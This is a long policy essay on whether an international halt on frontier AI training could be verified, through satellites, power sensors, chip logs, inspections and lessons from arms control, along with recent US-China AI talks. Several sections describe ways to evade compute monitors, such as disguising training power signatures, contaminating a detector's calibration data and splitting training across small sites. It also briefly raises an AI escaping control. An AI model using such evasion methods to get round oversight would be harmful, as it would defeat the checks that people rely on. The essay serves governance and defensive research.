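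An image of a data centre also does not show who is using it. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI acknowledging that it may not know who uses a site even when it has analysed the site perfectly. Several organisations now track construction by satellite, but when the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examined xAI's Colossus and a site in the United Arab Emirates, nobody had published a basic assessment of what the images can show.

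Electricity records can help identify data centres because they draw power steadily day and night, while most offices do not. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw power around the clock. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency sites in the United States, some with a capacity of up to 500 megawatts. A verifier would also need the local utility's cooperation, and a site with its own generators might not appear in the utility's records.

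Someone could train AI without a recognisable data centre. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* considers an evader who collects thousands of chips in small groups, each below the reporting limit, and links them. MIRI's draft agreement addresses this with a connection limit of 25 gigabits per second, faster than almost any home internet connection but much slower than the links inside an AI data centre. Baker and colleagues warn that developers are getting better at training over scattered sites, so satellites and inspections may become less useful. A record of every chip's owner would still help.

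### Inspecting declared sites

Inspectors inside a data centre could count the chips, check seals and cameras for tampering, and compare the building with its plans to look for hidden rooms. International inspectors already do similar work at nuclear facilities, but no government appears to have accepted such inspections for AI. Inspectors could also confirm that chips were switched off. Koopmanschap and Barten see a complete shutdown as the most reliable last resort, because an operator can cut the power to a whole building at a single point.

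An inspector cannot see what a running chip is calculating, but the chip could keep a log. Many chips already have some version of secure boot, a feature that lets a chip start only with approved software. That software could record every job and sign the record with a secret key. Developers have released a limited tool for making such signed records, but a log that the operator could not edit or switch off is still only a proposal.

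Baker and colleagues doubt that present chips could withstand a determined government. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security component, and in 2024 researchers found 55 flaws in Intel's and AMD's technologies for protecting confidential computations. Engineers often cannot repair such flaws after the chip leaves the factory. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites an assessment that found "low technological readiness" and no working prototypes for chips that would measure how much computing they do.

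### Trials with power sensors

A sensor outside the chip avoids the need to trust the chip. During training, the chips repeatedly calculate, exchange results and adjust the model's parameters, and this cycle leaves a pattern in the electric current.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe to the power cable of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings. The chip ran 17 language models and 25 non-AI programs. Their software distinguished between training, inference (running a finished model) and other computing with 97 per cent accuracy, even on models it had not seen before. They then disguised training in four ways. The software caught at least 99 per cent of attempts with three of the disguises. It caught only 48 to 88 per cent with the fourth, but a second test raised that to at least 98 per cent.

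A cheat would naturally disguise hidden training in a way that nobody had prepared for. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) therefore tests an approach proposed in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025), in which software learns only what permitted work looks like and flags everything else. In a day's test on a single H200 GPU, the software caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

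This monitor depends on a recording that contains only permitted work. When Kimpson added a minute and a half of training to about half an hour of the recordings that set the alarm's sensitivity, the monitor stopped detecting one of the disguised runs entirely and gave no sign that anything was wrong. The trial also used a small model and did not include an operator who kept adjusting the disguise to avoid detection.

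False alarms would be a problem at a larger scale. At Kimpson's rate, 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could probably ignore most of them by responding only when thousands of chips raise alarms at once, since a large training run needs that many, but this method would need its own trial.

A single meter for a whole data centre would be easier to install. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated one that measures the rise and fall in power with each training step, roughly once a second. It detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised runs. An operator could disguise a run by varying the amount of work in each step, and the most effective version of this method avoided detection in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations. Over a full day, the meter still detected at least 87 per cent of such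 runs. In small-scale training, the method also required about two to four times as much computing to get the same result.

That is a heavy burden for a secret project that already has too few chips. But the method has not been tested in a real data centre, where other machines with a similar rhythm could trigger false alarms. It also relies on all the chips taking each step together, so it might miss training that works differently.

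### Checking the declared work

A power meter cannot show that a permitted training run is the one the operator declared. Verifiers could repeat random parts of the run on their own chips and check whether the results roughly match. Researchers have developed protocols for this, but Baker and colleagues warn that an operator might invent records that pass the test for a run that never happened. Verifiers could also tap the cables between chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device for this, but only as a schematic design, and tapping every connection would require manufacturers to redesign some of the hardware next to the chips.

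Most of this research is about training. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) left the detection of forbidden uses of finished models to later work. That was reasonable in 2024, but it becomes a serious gap if running existing models is enough to do the research that a halt forbids.

### Employees and spies

Frontier projects involve many people. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 to Llama 3 and Google 1,254 to Gemini, and those lists probably omit others, such as the people who build and maintain the data centres. Baker and colleagues suggest showing employees some of what their employer has declared, arranging regular private meetings with inspectors, and rewarding people who report violations. Interviews could also expose people whose accounts conflict.

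These methods already exist in other fields, and governments could start using them quickly. They could reveal almost any kind of cheating, including a hidden site or a tampered sensor. They work less well against a small, loyal team under close surveillance, and the team will need fewer people as AI takes over more of the research. An employee in an authoritarian country would also take a much greater risk by speaking up. Better lie detectors might help, but Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing them because governments could abuse them.

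Intelligence agencies can check on a rival without its permission by recruiting an employee, intercepting messages or hacking a supplier, and they may find sites too small for satellites to recognise. Diplomats call a state's own tools for checking compliance "national technical means". These tools exist today, but the public cannot know how well they would work against a secret AI project. An agency may also be unable to show its evidence to other governments without exposing its source.

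### Five hidden sites

Suppose a country has five hidden sites and each has a 30 per cent chance of discovery. If the chances are independent, the probability of finding at least one is

1 − 0.7^5 ≈ 0.83

The sites would probably not be independent, however, because the same security service would hide all five, perhaps with the same type of building and the same front companies. Suppose there is an even chance that the service is good at hiding them. If it is, each site has a 5 per cent chance of discovery, and if it is not, each has a 55 per cent chance. The average is still 30 per cent, but the chance of finding at least one site falls to about 60 per cent. If all five sites depended on a single trick, so that investigators would find either all of them or none, the chance would be only 30 per cent.

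Using several verification methods helps most when they fail for different reasons. A satellite can't see chips in a basement, for example, but the electrician who wired it would know they were there. Finding one of five hidden sites could also lead to the others if they share a supplier, though it is just as possible that the other four would keep operating.

Searches also produce false alarms. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that between about 1,300 and 30,000 data centres worldwide have room for at least 1,000 H100s. If a government screened 10,000 buildings with a test that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of them, it would have to investigate about 100 innocent sites along with any real ones.

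### A fixed cap allows more each year

Better training methods make the search harder every year. If they improve by a factor of *r* each year, a fixed cap on training compute allows *r*^3 times as much effective compute after three years. A job that needs 10,000 chips today would need correspondingly fewer:

| Yearly improvement | Effective compute under the same cap after three years | Chips for a job that needs 10,000 today | Power |
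|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 27 times | 370 | About 0.4 MW |
| 6 times | 216 times | 46 | About 46 kW |
| 16 times | 4,096 times | 2 or 3 | About 2.5 kW |

At the lowest rate, a site that satellites can recognise today would shrink to something like the air-conditioned basement of an office block. At the highest rate, it would use about as much power as an electric kettle.

The lowest rate has the firmest basis. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) studied models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, or falls to roughly a third in a year. The paper's range of 5 to 14 months means yearly improvements of 1.8 to 5.3 times. A sixfold yearly improvement is just above that range, and a 16-fold improvement is far above it.

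People disagree about the rate of progress partly because they count different things. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text. Since 2023, developers have also made large gains by training models to reason and by training small models on the outputs of bigger ones. Including these gains gives a higher rate. Some of that progress would probably run out under a halt, because developers would not be allowed to build larger models for small ones to learn from.

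The rate of progress may also be lower. Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), found that much of the measured improvement comes from methods that help large models far more than small ones. If they are right, a low cap would lose its effect more slowly than the table suggests. How long a cap stays effective therefore depends heavily on where governments set it, and the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. Threefold yearly progress would make up that thousandfold difference in about six years, and sixteenfold yearly progress would do so in two and a half.

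Scher and colleagues expect that by the time an agreement takes effect, models trained at their compute cap will be more capable, perhaps much more. Governments could lower the cap and restrict research, but they would then have to find ever smaller sites and check what researchers think about. Baker and colleagues conclude that no compute limit is likely to work indefinitely. They see verification as a way to gain time for defences, which is less than supporters of a permanent ban need.

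### Secret military computing

Military sites are the hardest to check because many of the usual warning signs are missing or have an innocent explanation. An army already vets its staff, guards its buildings and hides many of its purchases. It may not need planning permission, and it can generate its own power and close the airspace overhead. Its codebreakers and weapons designers also have a legitimate use for powerful computers. Turning inspectors away would prove little, since an army would probably do so even if it were obeying the rules.

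*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* argues that checks have to withstand deliberate cheating if an agreement covers military systems and cheating could bring a strategic advantage. Its author expects checking only totals, such as the overall amount of training, would not be enough. That would be a problem for the lighter checks that MIRI's draft allows at sensitive sites.

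In the Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) assume that armed forces will use AI for secret work and that a treaty might have to cover it. They judge that governments cannot yet verify rules on computing in data centres but could after five years of serious effort. They expect verification of AI in weapons to remain limited even then. A halt would depend mostly on the data-centre rules, because frontier models are trained in data centres. But the Oxford plan relies on installing special equipment there, and a government is unlikely to install it at a secret base.

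Harack and colleagues also recommend keeping AI equipment away from sensitive sites where possible. An agreement could go further and ban large AI clusters from secret bases. Inspectors who found one would not need to know what it was computing, because its presence would be a violation. Armed forces would have to run their largest AI jobs at declared sites, which many would resist.

### What inspectors might learn

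A government might refuse inspections even if it was not cheating. In "Why Arms Control Is So Rare" (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that inspections thorough enough to catch cheating may also reveal information that helps an enemy. If no level of inspection is both thorough enough for one side and safe enough for the other, the two cannot make a deal, even though both would prefer one to an arms race.

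The dilemma is severe for AI. To check a training run thoroughly, inspectors might want its code, data and finished model, which are what a rival would most like to steal. If the agreement later collapsed, the rival could use them to catch up. It could also use a list of data centres to choose targets for attack.

One answer is to collect less information. A power meter reveals much less than a copy of the code, and Baker and colleagues would let the operator examine the meter's design, take apart a random sample of the meters and limit what they can transmit. The disadvantage is lower accuracy. For the smallest margin of error, verifiers might need a sensor on every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them. One per rack would be cheaper but could miss a small amount of forbidden work.

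Software could also do some of the inspecting. Both sides can check in advance that a program will report only whether a test was passed, whereas a human inspector may remember everything she sees. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic examined the code together, then ran it on private data without showing that data to one another. The demonstration used confidential computing, a commercial technology that protects data while a chip processes it. Harack thinks confidential computing is good enough for most commercial models but would not rely on it against the United States or China.

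For more sensitive work, Harack suggests a neutral data centre that both sides guard. During training, the operator's hardware would produce a cryptographic commitment, a short code calculated from the data. Nobody could work out the data from the code, but any later change to the data would produce a different code. The operator would then bring the original data to the neutral centre, where a program would check it against the commitment, run the agreed tests and release only the results. The tests could stay secret too, which matters because a test for knowledge of biological weapons may contain dangerous information, and an operator who knew the questions could train a model to pass.

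This is probably the most promising way around the dilemma for declared data centres. But nobody has built such a centre for rival powers, and each side would have to be sure that the other had not tampered with the chips inside. A commitment also proves only that the operator has not altered the data it brings, not that the data is complete, so inspectors would still need to account for the rest of the chips' time. It would not reveal a hidden site either.

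### How soon is soon enough?

Finding a violation is useful only if other governments still have time to act. Against a breakout, a dash to the forbidden capability before others can respond, the latest useful moment for detection is

detection time = training time − time to confirm − time to respond

Suppose governments need two months to confirm a suspicion and two more to agree on a response and carry it out. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the time left for detection is:

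| Chips | Size of forbidden run | Training time | Time left for detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10^26 FLOP | 290 days | 170 days |
| 100,000 | 10^26 FLOP | 29 days | None |
| 100,000 | 10^27 FLOP | 290 days | 170 days |

Governments would therefore have about five and a half months to detect a hidden site of 10,000 chips aiming for 10^26 operations. If the site had 100,000 chips, they would have to find it before training began. That may be possible, because data centres of this size take months or years to build. But nobody knows how large a training run would produce a superintelligence, so a government that wanted to be safe would have to plan for the shorter deadlines.

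The margin would also shrink as methods improved. If methods became three times as efficient in a year, the 10,000-chip site could then get the same result in 97 days, less than the four months governments need to confirm and respond. They would then have to find that site, too, before training began.

Monitoring at a declared site might raise an alarm within seconds or hours, but deciding how to respond would take longer. Baker and colleagues suggest responding to ambiguous evidence in steps, starting with a request for an explanation and moving on to a closer investigation, a temporary shutdown and partial penalties. This makes a false accusation less likely but gives a cheating member chances to stall. Members would therefore do better to agree in advance that expelling inspectors, or refusing to switch the chips off during an investigation, is itself a violation.

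## What do earlier arms-control agreements show?

No country has yet been bound by a halt on AI, so the closest evidence on whether one would hold comes from weapons treaties. Few of these treaties include real checks on compliance. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, counts more than a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements. Outside the nuclear field, he finds only two major ones since the Second World War, on chemical weapons and on conventional forces in Europe.

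*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022), a study from the Center for a New American Security, looks at attempts to limit weapons, from ancient bans on poisoned arrows to modern treaties. It concludes that success depends on whether states want a limit and can make it work. States weigh a weapon's military value against its horror, and usually give more weight to its value. Medieval armies, for instance, ignored the popes' ban on the crossbow because crossbows were too useful. A workable limit needs a clear line, rules that armed forces can follow, and a way to check whether others comply. It also helps if only a few countries have to agree, as in the Cold War. Whether an agreement was legally binding made little difference, since governments mostly kept to limits because they feared that their enemies would respond in kind.

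### A decisive weapon with one owner

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up. Bernard Baruch, its delegate to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous step in nuclear production, starting with the uranium mines. Its inspectors would look for secret nuclear work, and no country could veto punishment for violations.

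Baruch took the central idea from a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal. Its members doubted that inspectors could police national uranium plants, because the same plant can supply a power station or a bomb. If only the authority could run such plants, any other plant would be a violation, whatever its purpose. A cap on training compute relies on similar reasoning, since inspectors who find a training run above the cap don't need to determine what the model is for.

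Under the Baruch Plan of 1946, the United States would have given up its atomic bombs only once international controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to endorse the plan that December. Soviet spies had already infiltrated the American bomb project, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Some blame the failure of the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, on Cold War tensions, worries about sovereignty, secrecy and American domestic politics. In another, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. China could say the same of a halt today, because even under MIRI's low cap, American companies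 could keep running better models than Chinese companies on several times as many chips. A halt would avoid one of the plan's problems, though, because neither country has a superintelligence to hand over and both could stop on the same day.

The episode also bears on MIRI's hope that a disaster or near miss will create the political will for a halt. Zaidi and Dafoe, whom Hatz also reviews, find that between 1944 and 1951 governments seriously considered proposals that would normally have looked naive. Hiroshima had frightened people enough to make Baruch's offer possible, but the United States and the Soviet Union still could not agree on which of them should make the first concession.

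### Treaties with and without inspectors

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 required much less of the countries that already had the bomb. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China could keep their nuclear weapons if they promised to negotiate towards disarmament. Every other member promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology. Members may even enrich uranium if inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can check what happens to it.

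In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) quote an American official who explained in 1967 why the treaty needed inspectors. He wrote that intelligence agencies could often find a nuclear plant but usually could not tell what was happening inside. The same is true of data centres. West German officials feared that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but they also thought inspections would give Moscow less reason to attack by showing that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb.

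In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them now. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea left it. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while it was a member, and after the programme was discovered the IAEA sought wider powers to look for undeclared sites. The treaty is not the only reason so few countries have nuclear weapons, since American pressure and protection also persuaded several allies to do without them.

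But the treaty did not stop the leading nuclear powers from building more weapons. The Soviet arsenal roughly quadrupled between 1968 and the mid-1980s. The treaty is therefore a better model for keeping other countries from building superintelligence than for getting the United States and China to halt. Boudreaux and colleagues write that the superpowers agreed to it only when each was vulnerable to the other and both stood to gain from keeping nuclear weapons from other countries. They think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers agree on what a stable balance would look like.

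The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 was stricter on paper, because it banned every member, however powerful, from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. But it had no inspectors, and a country that suspected another of cheating could only complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union was one of the convention's original sponsors, but it expanded its biological weapons programme anyway. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected the truth but could not prove it, and the scale of the programme became clear only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes, defected to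 Britain in 1989. It took about 15 years for an insider to expose the secret, so the staff of a large AI project might not expose it quickly either.

The United States renounced its biological weapons in 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who later moved to America, said he had assumed the Americans were lying. A country that stops alone, without letting anyone check, may not be believed. This weakens the argument that a rival would slow down and take more care once its competitor had dropped out.

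The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, combines a complete ban with inspections. Members must destroy their stocks and declare plants that handle certain chemicals, and inspectors then visit those plants. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats the convention as a model for AI because many of the ingredients and factories for chemical weapons have civilian uses and production is easy to hide. The chemical industry pressed for limits on the inspections to protect its trade secrets, and AI companies would surely do the same.

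A member can also demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site in another country, which goes ahead unless three-quarters of the governing council votes against it. The United States, Russia and China all accepted this rule, so great powers do not always insist on the kind of veto MIRI's draft would give them. But no member appears ever to have demanded such an inspection, and an American law lets the president refuse one on national-security grounds.

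By July 2023 inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every declared chemical weapons stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes of chemicals. Undeclared weapons are harder to eliminate. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes, but international investigators concluded that its air force dropped sarin on a town in 2017. A halt to AI development would face the same problem with hidden data centres.

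### A ban on a whole class of missiles

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is a closer precedent for a halt, because two rivals gave up weapons that both valued. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and by 1991 they had destroyed nearly 2,700. The ban also covered missiles with conventional warheads. Scharre and Lamberth point out that several Cold War treaties limited whole types of missile in this way because a rival could see the missile but not what was inside its warhead.

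Inspectors under the INF Treaty watched missiles being destroyed, visited bases at short notice and stood guard outside one missile factory in each country. They still had trouble telling the banned Soviet SS-20 from the permitted SS-25 when the missiles were in their canisters. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons coming through the canister wall. Hickey, another author in Hatz's review, concludes from the treaty that governments should make permitted and restricted AI systems technically easier to tell apart. For example, they could require permitted work to use slower connections between chips.

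Both governments worried that inspectors would learn about other weapons, so they agreed to end the inspections after 13 years and rely on their own intelligence. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019. American officials also complained that China, which had never joined, was free to build missiles that the United States could not. If two countries agreed to halt AI development, one of them could also cheat, and countries outside the agreement could grow stronger. Better training methods could also let an outsider catch up much faster than China built its missiles.

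### Why dual-use technology resists control

Almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, so Vaynman and Volpe do not think dual use by itself rules out a treaty. They ask how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use, and how widely the technology has spread through the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors have to see more to catch a violation when the uses look alike, and their inspections reveal more secrets unrelated to the treaty when the technology is widespread.

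Vaynman and Volpe sorted 24 weapons technologies on this basis, counting some more than once because they changed over time:

| | Military use easy to recognise | Military use hard to recognise |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Long-range rockets since 1970: agreements with various checks | Nuclear and chemical weapons: agreements with intrusive inspections |
| **Many uses** | Warships, aircraft and tanks: agreements with few or restricted inspections | Cyber weapons, recent drones and modern satellites: no agreements |

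They call the bottom-right corner the "dead zone". The only treaty they found there is the Biological Weapons Convention, with its lack of inspectors. (Chemical weapons are a mixed case, because armies use them for little but industry uses similar chemicals widely.)

Military and civilian uses of a technology can become easier to tell apart over time, which can make limits easier to agree on. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a freeze on ballistic missiles, largely because the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for its space programme and refused inspections. By the early 1970s many long-range missiles sat in underground silos, while space rockets had grown bigger and took off from well-known sites. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits.

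Satellites became harder to regulate because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons.

Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone. A data centre looks the same whether its chips are training a chatbot or a system for planning air strikes. Developers use much the same methods for both, the Pentagon already runs commercial models, and an operator can switch a model from civilian to military work in minutes. AI also has a very wide range of uses, and an extra copy of a model costs very little. Inspectors in a commercial data centre might learn about the banks, drug companies and armed forces that rent computing power there.

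Vaynman and Volpe were considering limits on military AI, and their argument is weaker against a halt. A cap on training would apply to civilian and military runs alike, so inspectors would need to know a run's size but not its purpose. Millions of people use frontier models, but few organisations train them, and they do so at great expense. Frontier training is therefore closer to nuclear technology, where states have accepted inspections. Inspections could still expose secrets, because companies often train models and serve customers in the same buildings. Separate buildings for training would reduce that risk, but companies would have to pay for them.

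The evidence for the dead zone is also weaker than the table suggests. It rests on five cases, including motor vehicles, which governments had little reason to ban. Vaynman and Volpe left out technologies such as electricity that improve weapons but aren't weapons themselves, and AI is arguably one of them.

As an alternative, they suggest that governments regulate how states use AI instead of what they build. They admit that other states could then respond only after the damage was done. Responding afterwards might be tolerable for a cyberattack on a bank, but it would be of little use against a superintelligence that nobody could switch off.

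### Chips and uranium

In the RAND study *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) says nuclear-style governance may suit AI that poses serious risks, takes substantial resources to acquire, and depends on physical assets that governments can monitor. Frontier training meets the last two conditions, and many people think it meets the first. A handful of companies supply the best chips, much as a few suppliers once controlled the equipment for making nuclear fuel. This similarity is the strongest part of the comparison, but it applies only to the inputs to AI development.

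*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues the opposite, that AI is harder to control than nuclear, chemical or biological weapons in every respect. It says that barriers to entry are low and that AI software is impossible to observe. That is fair for small models, but not for a training run that fills a building with chips and draws as much power as a town.

The comparison gets weaker as training methods improve, because training an equally capable model takes fewer chips each year, while even a well-designed bomb still needs kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Vermeer suggests looking at the rules for genetic engineering for AI that is dangerous but easy to obtain, which frontier AI may become.

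Nuclear inspectors also know roughly how much material could make a bomb. The IAEA uses approximate figures of 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Nobody has an equivalent figure for training a superintelligence.

Sastry and colleagues, in a work that Hatz reviews, observe that chips do not give off radiation that could reveal them. The release of a trained model also has no close nuclear parallel. Unlike someone who steals a single bomb, someone who steals a model can run as many copies as their chips allow, and the register of training runs will not show those copies.

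Frontier AI also differs from nuclear weapons in its commercial value. A country that gave up nuclear weapons could still build nuclear power stations, but a halt on frontier AI would also stop companies from developing better models for medicine and industry. Companies would keep their existing models, so they would lose less than under a complete ban on AI, but the loss would grow each year as people thought about what they were missing.

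Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, add that a country either has the bomb or does not, and that even an old bomb transforms its strategic position. They see AI's strategic value as a matter of degree. They are right about today's models, which makes it hard to decide where to set a limit. But if the first superintelligence gave its owner decisive power, as many supporters of racing believe, it would resemble the bomb more than Horowitz and Kahn allow. It would be inconsistent to use the nuclear comparison to justify a race but reject it when someone proposes a treaty.

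### Would states judge superintelligence not worth having?

Most successful bans in Scharre and Lamberth's study cover weapons that were not very effective. Nuclear weapons are more horrible than poison gas, but states have given up gas and kept nuclear weapons because gas is much less useful. Governments banned lasers that blind people permanently but allowed ones that dazzle them temporarily, which do nearly the same job. Germany withdrew a saw-backed bayonet during the First World War because its usefulness didn't justify the danger to soldiers who carried it, whom British and French troops were reportedly torturing and killing.

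A superintelligence that did what its owner wanted would be the most useful weapon ever built, and on this record a ban would probably fail. But if nobody could control it, it would be like a plague that infects the army that released it, and a government would have good reason not to build it even if it trusted no other government. The case for a ban therefore depends on convincing governments that they could not control what they built. The Pentagon does not yet seem convinced, given the instruction in Hegseth's memorandum to worry less about "imperfect alignment".

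Rivals may also reach different conclusions about the same weapon. In 1969 American officials considered biological weapons slow and unpredictable, and they had nuclear weapons to rely on. Soviet officials knew of these drawbacks and had nuclear weapons too, but they built an industry around anthrax and smallpox.

AI poses a further difficulty, because models may keep getting more useful right up to the one that escapes control, and nobody knows which one that would be. A government could want to avoid superintelligence and still want the model just below it. A ban that drew the line at the last safe model would be very hard to write, so supporters of a halt want to stop well short of that point, even though this means giving up some useful systems.

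Scharre and Lamberth's cases also show how poor drafting could undermine such a ban. They think bans on weapons that do not yet exist work better when they specify the purpose rather than technical details, which soon go out of date. In 1899 delegates at The Hague banned projectiles that spread poison gas, but in the First World War Germany released gas from canisters. A cap on training operations is also a technical detail that engineers could get round. To guard against this, MIRI's draft also bans superintelligence in general and allows the limits to change.

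Fear of a response in kind kept many of these limits in force. The same fear could restrain both sides while neither had a superintelligence, because each would know that if it resumed training, the other would too. But if the first superintelligence proved decisive, the threat would no longer deter a side that had built one, so the other would have to act on signs of cheating before the work was finished.

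## Would governments agree, and what have they agreed so far?

The American and Chinese governments have agreed to discuss the risks of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. Their leaders have also affirmed that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons and, according to an American official, that humans should take part in major military decisions. None of this limits how capable an AI system either country may build, or how fast. The steps are not treaties or legally binding, and no inspectors check compliance.

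### From Lima to Washington

The oldest of these commitments dates from 16 November 2024, when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in Lima, Peru. Both governments reported that the two leaders had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The United States gave up nothing by this, since its 2022 nuclear policy already promised to keep a human "in the loop". The statement also covers only the decision itself, so a president could make that decision himself and still base it on a false warning from an AI system.

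U.S. and Chinese officials had met in Geneva earlier in 2024 to discuss AI more broadly, but they announced no agreement. During Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). The two sides kept chip export controls out of that discussion. This probably made agreement easier, but a halt would require them to discuss chips in great detail.

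Both governments announced the results after Xi's state visit to Washington later that week. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, and the Chinese wording below comes from Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

| | White House | Xinhua |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence" (SI) | "Artificial intelligence" (AI) |
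| Purpose of the dialogue | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next round | By November 2026 | In November |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A communication channel for AI-related incidents |

The two governments' texts are almost identical in substance but differ on the name. The White House announced that both sides had agreed to use "super intelligence", and Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like it. China's Foreign Ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, and kept writing "artificial intelligence". Since the American government uses "super intelligence" for AI of every kind, the two texts probably cover the same systems, and neither is specifically about superintelligence.

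Neither the United States nor China has explained what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other. The United States and the Soviet Union were more specific in a similar 1971 agreement on nuclear weapons. Each promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon and lead to war.

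Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports that, according to China's Commerce Ministry, Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who lead the trade talks, will also lead the AI dialogue and have already held a first session. Their direct access to their leaders is an advantage. But the dialogue might not survive a serious quarrel over trade, and the current trade truce runs only until about 10 January.

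In a separate effort, the Chinese and American militaries plan to sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's list of results from the September summit, which NDTV Profit's *China, US Reach Agreements On Iran, Trade, Military Crisis Prevention* (2026) summarises. Such a link is useful only if both sides answer calls. In February 2023, after American aircraft shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart.

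### What the leaders said in Shenzhen

On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them. He warned against "illusions" about their differences. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) also reports his remark that the governments were still setting up the incident channel.

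Exchanging test methods would be a step forward if it happened, because two governments that test models in the same way can at least argue about the same results. But Bessent did not suggest that either government would have to keep a model off the market if the model failed the tests.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders wanted humans to "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and had ruled out letting SI carry out major military actions on its own. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent considered this one of the trip's main achievements.

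VOA reports that no written statement from the talks recorded this understanding. It therefore rests on what Bessent said in a television interview. Rediff (2026) quotes Bessent alongside Xinhua, which reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control". Xi's remark is compatible with Bessent's account, but it is advice about AI in general, not a joint rule for armed forces.

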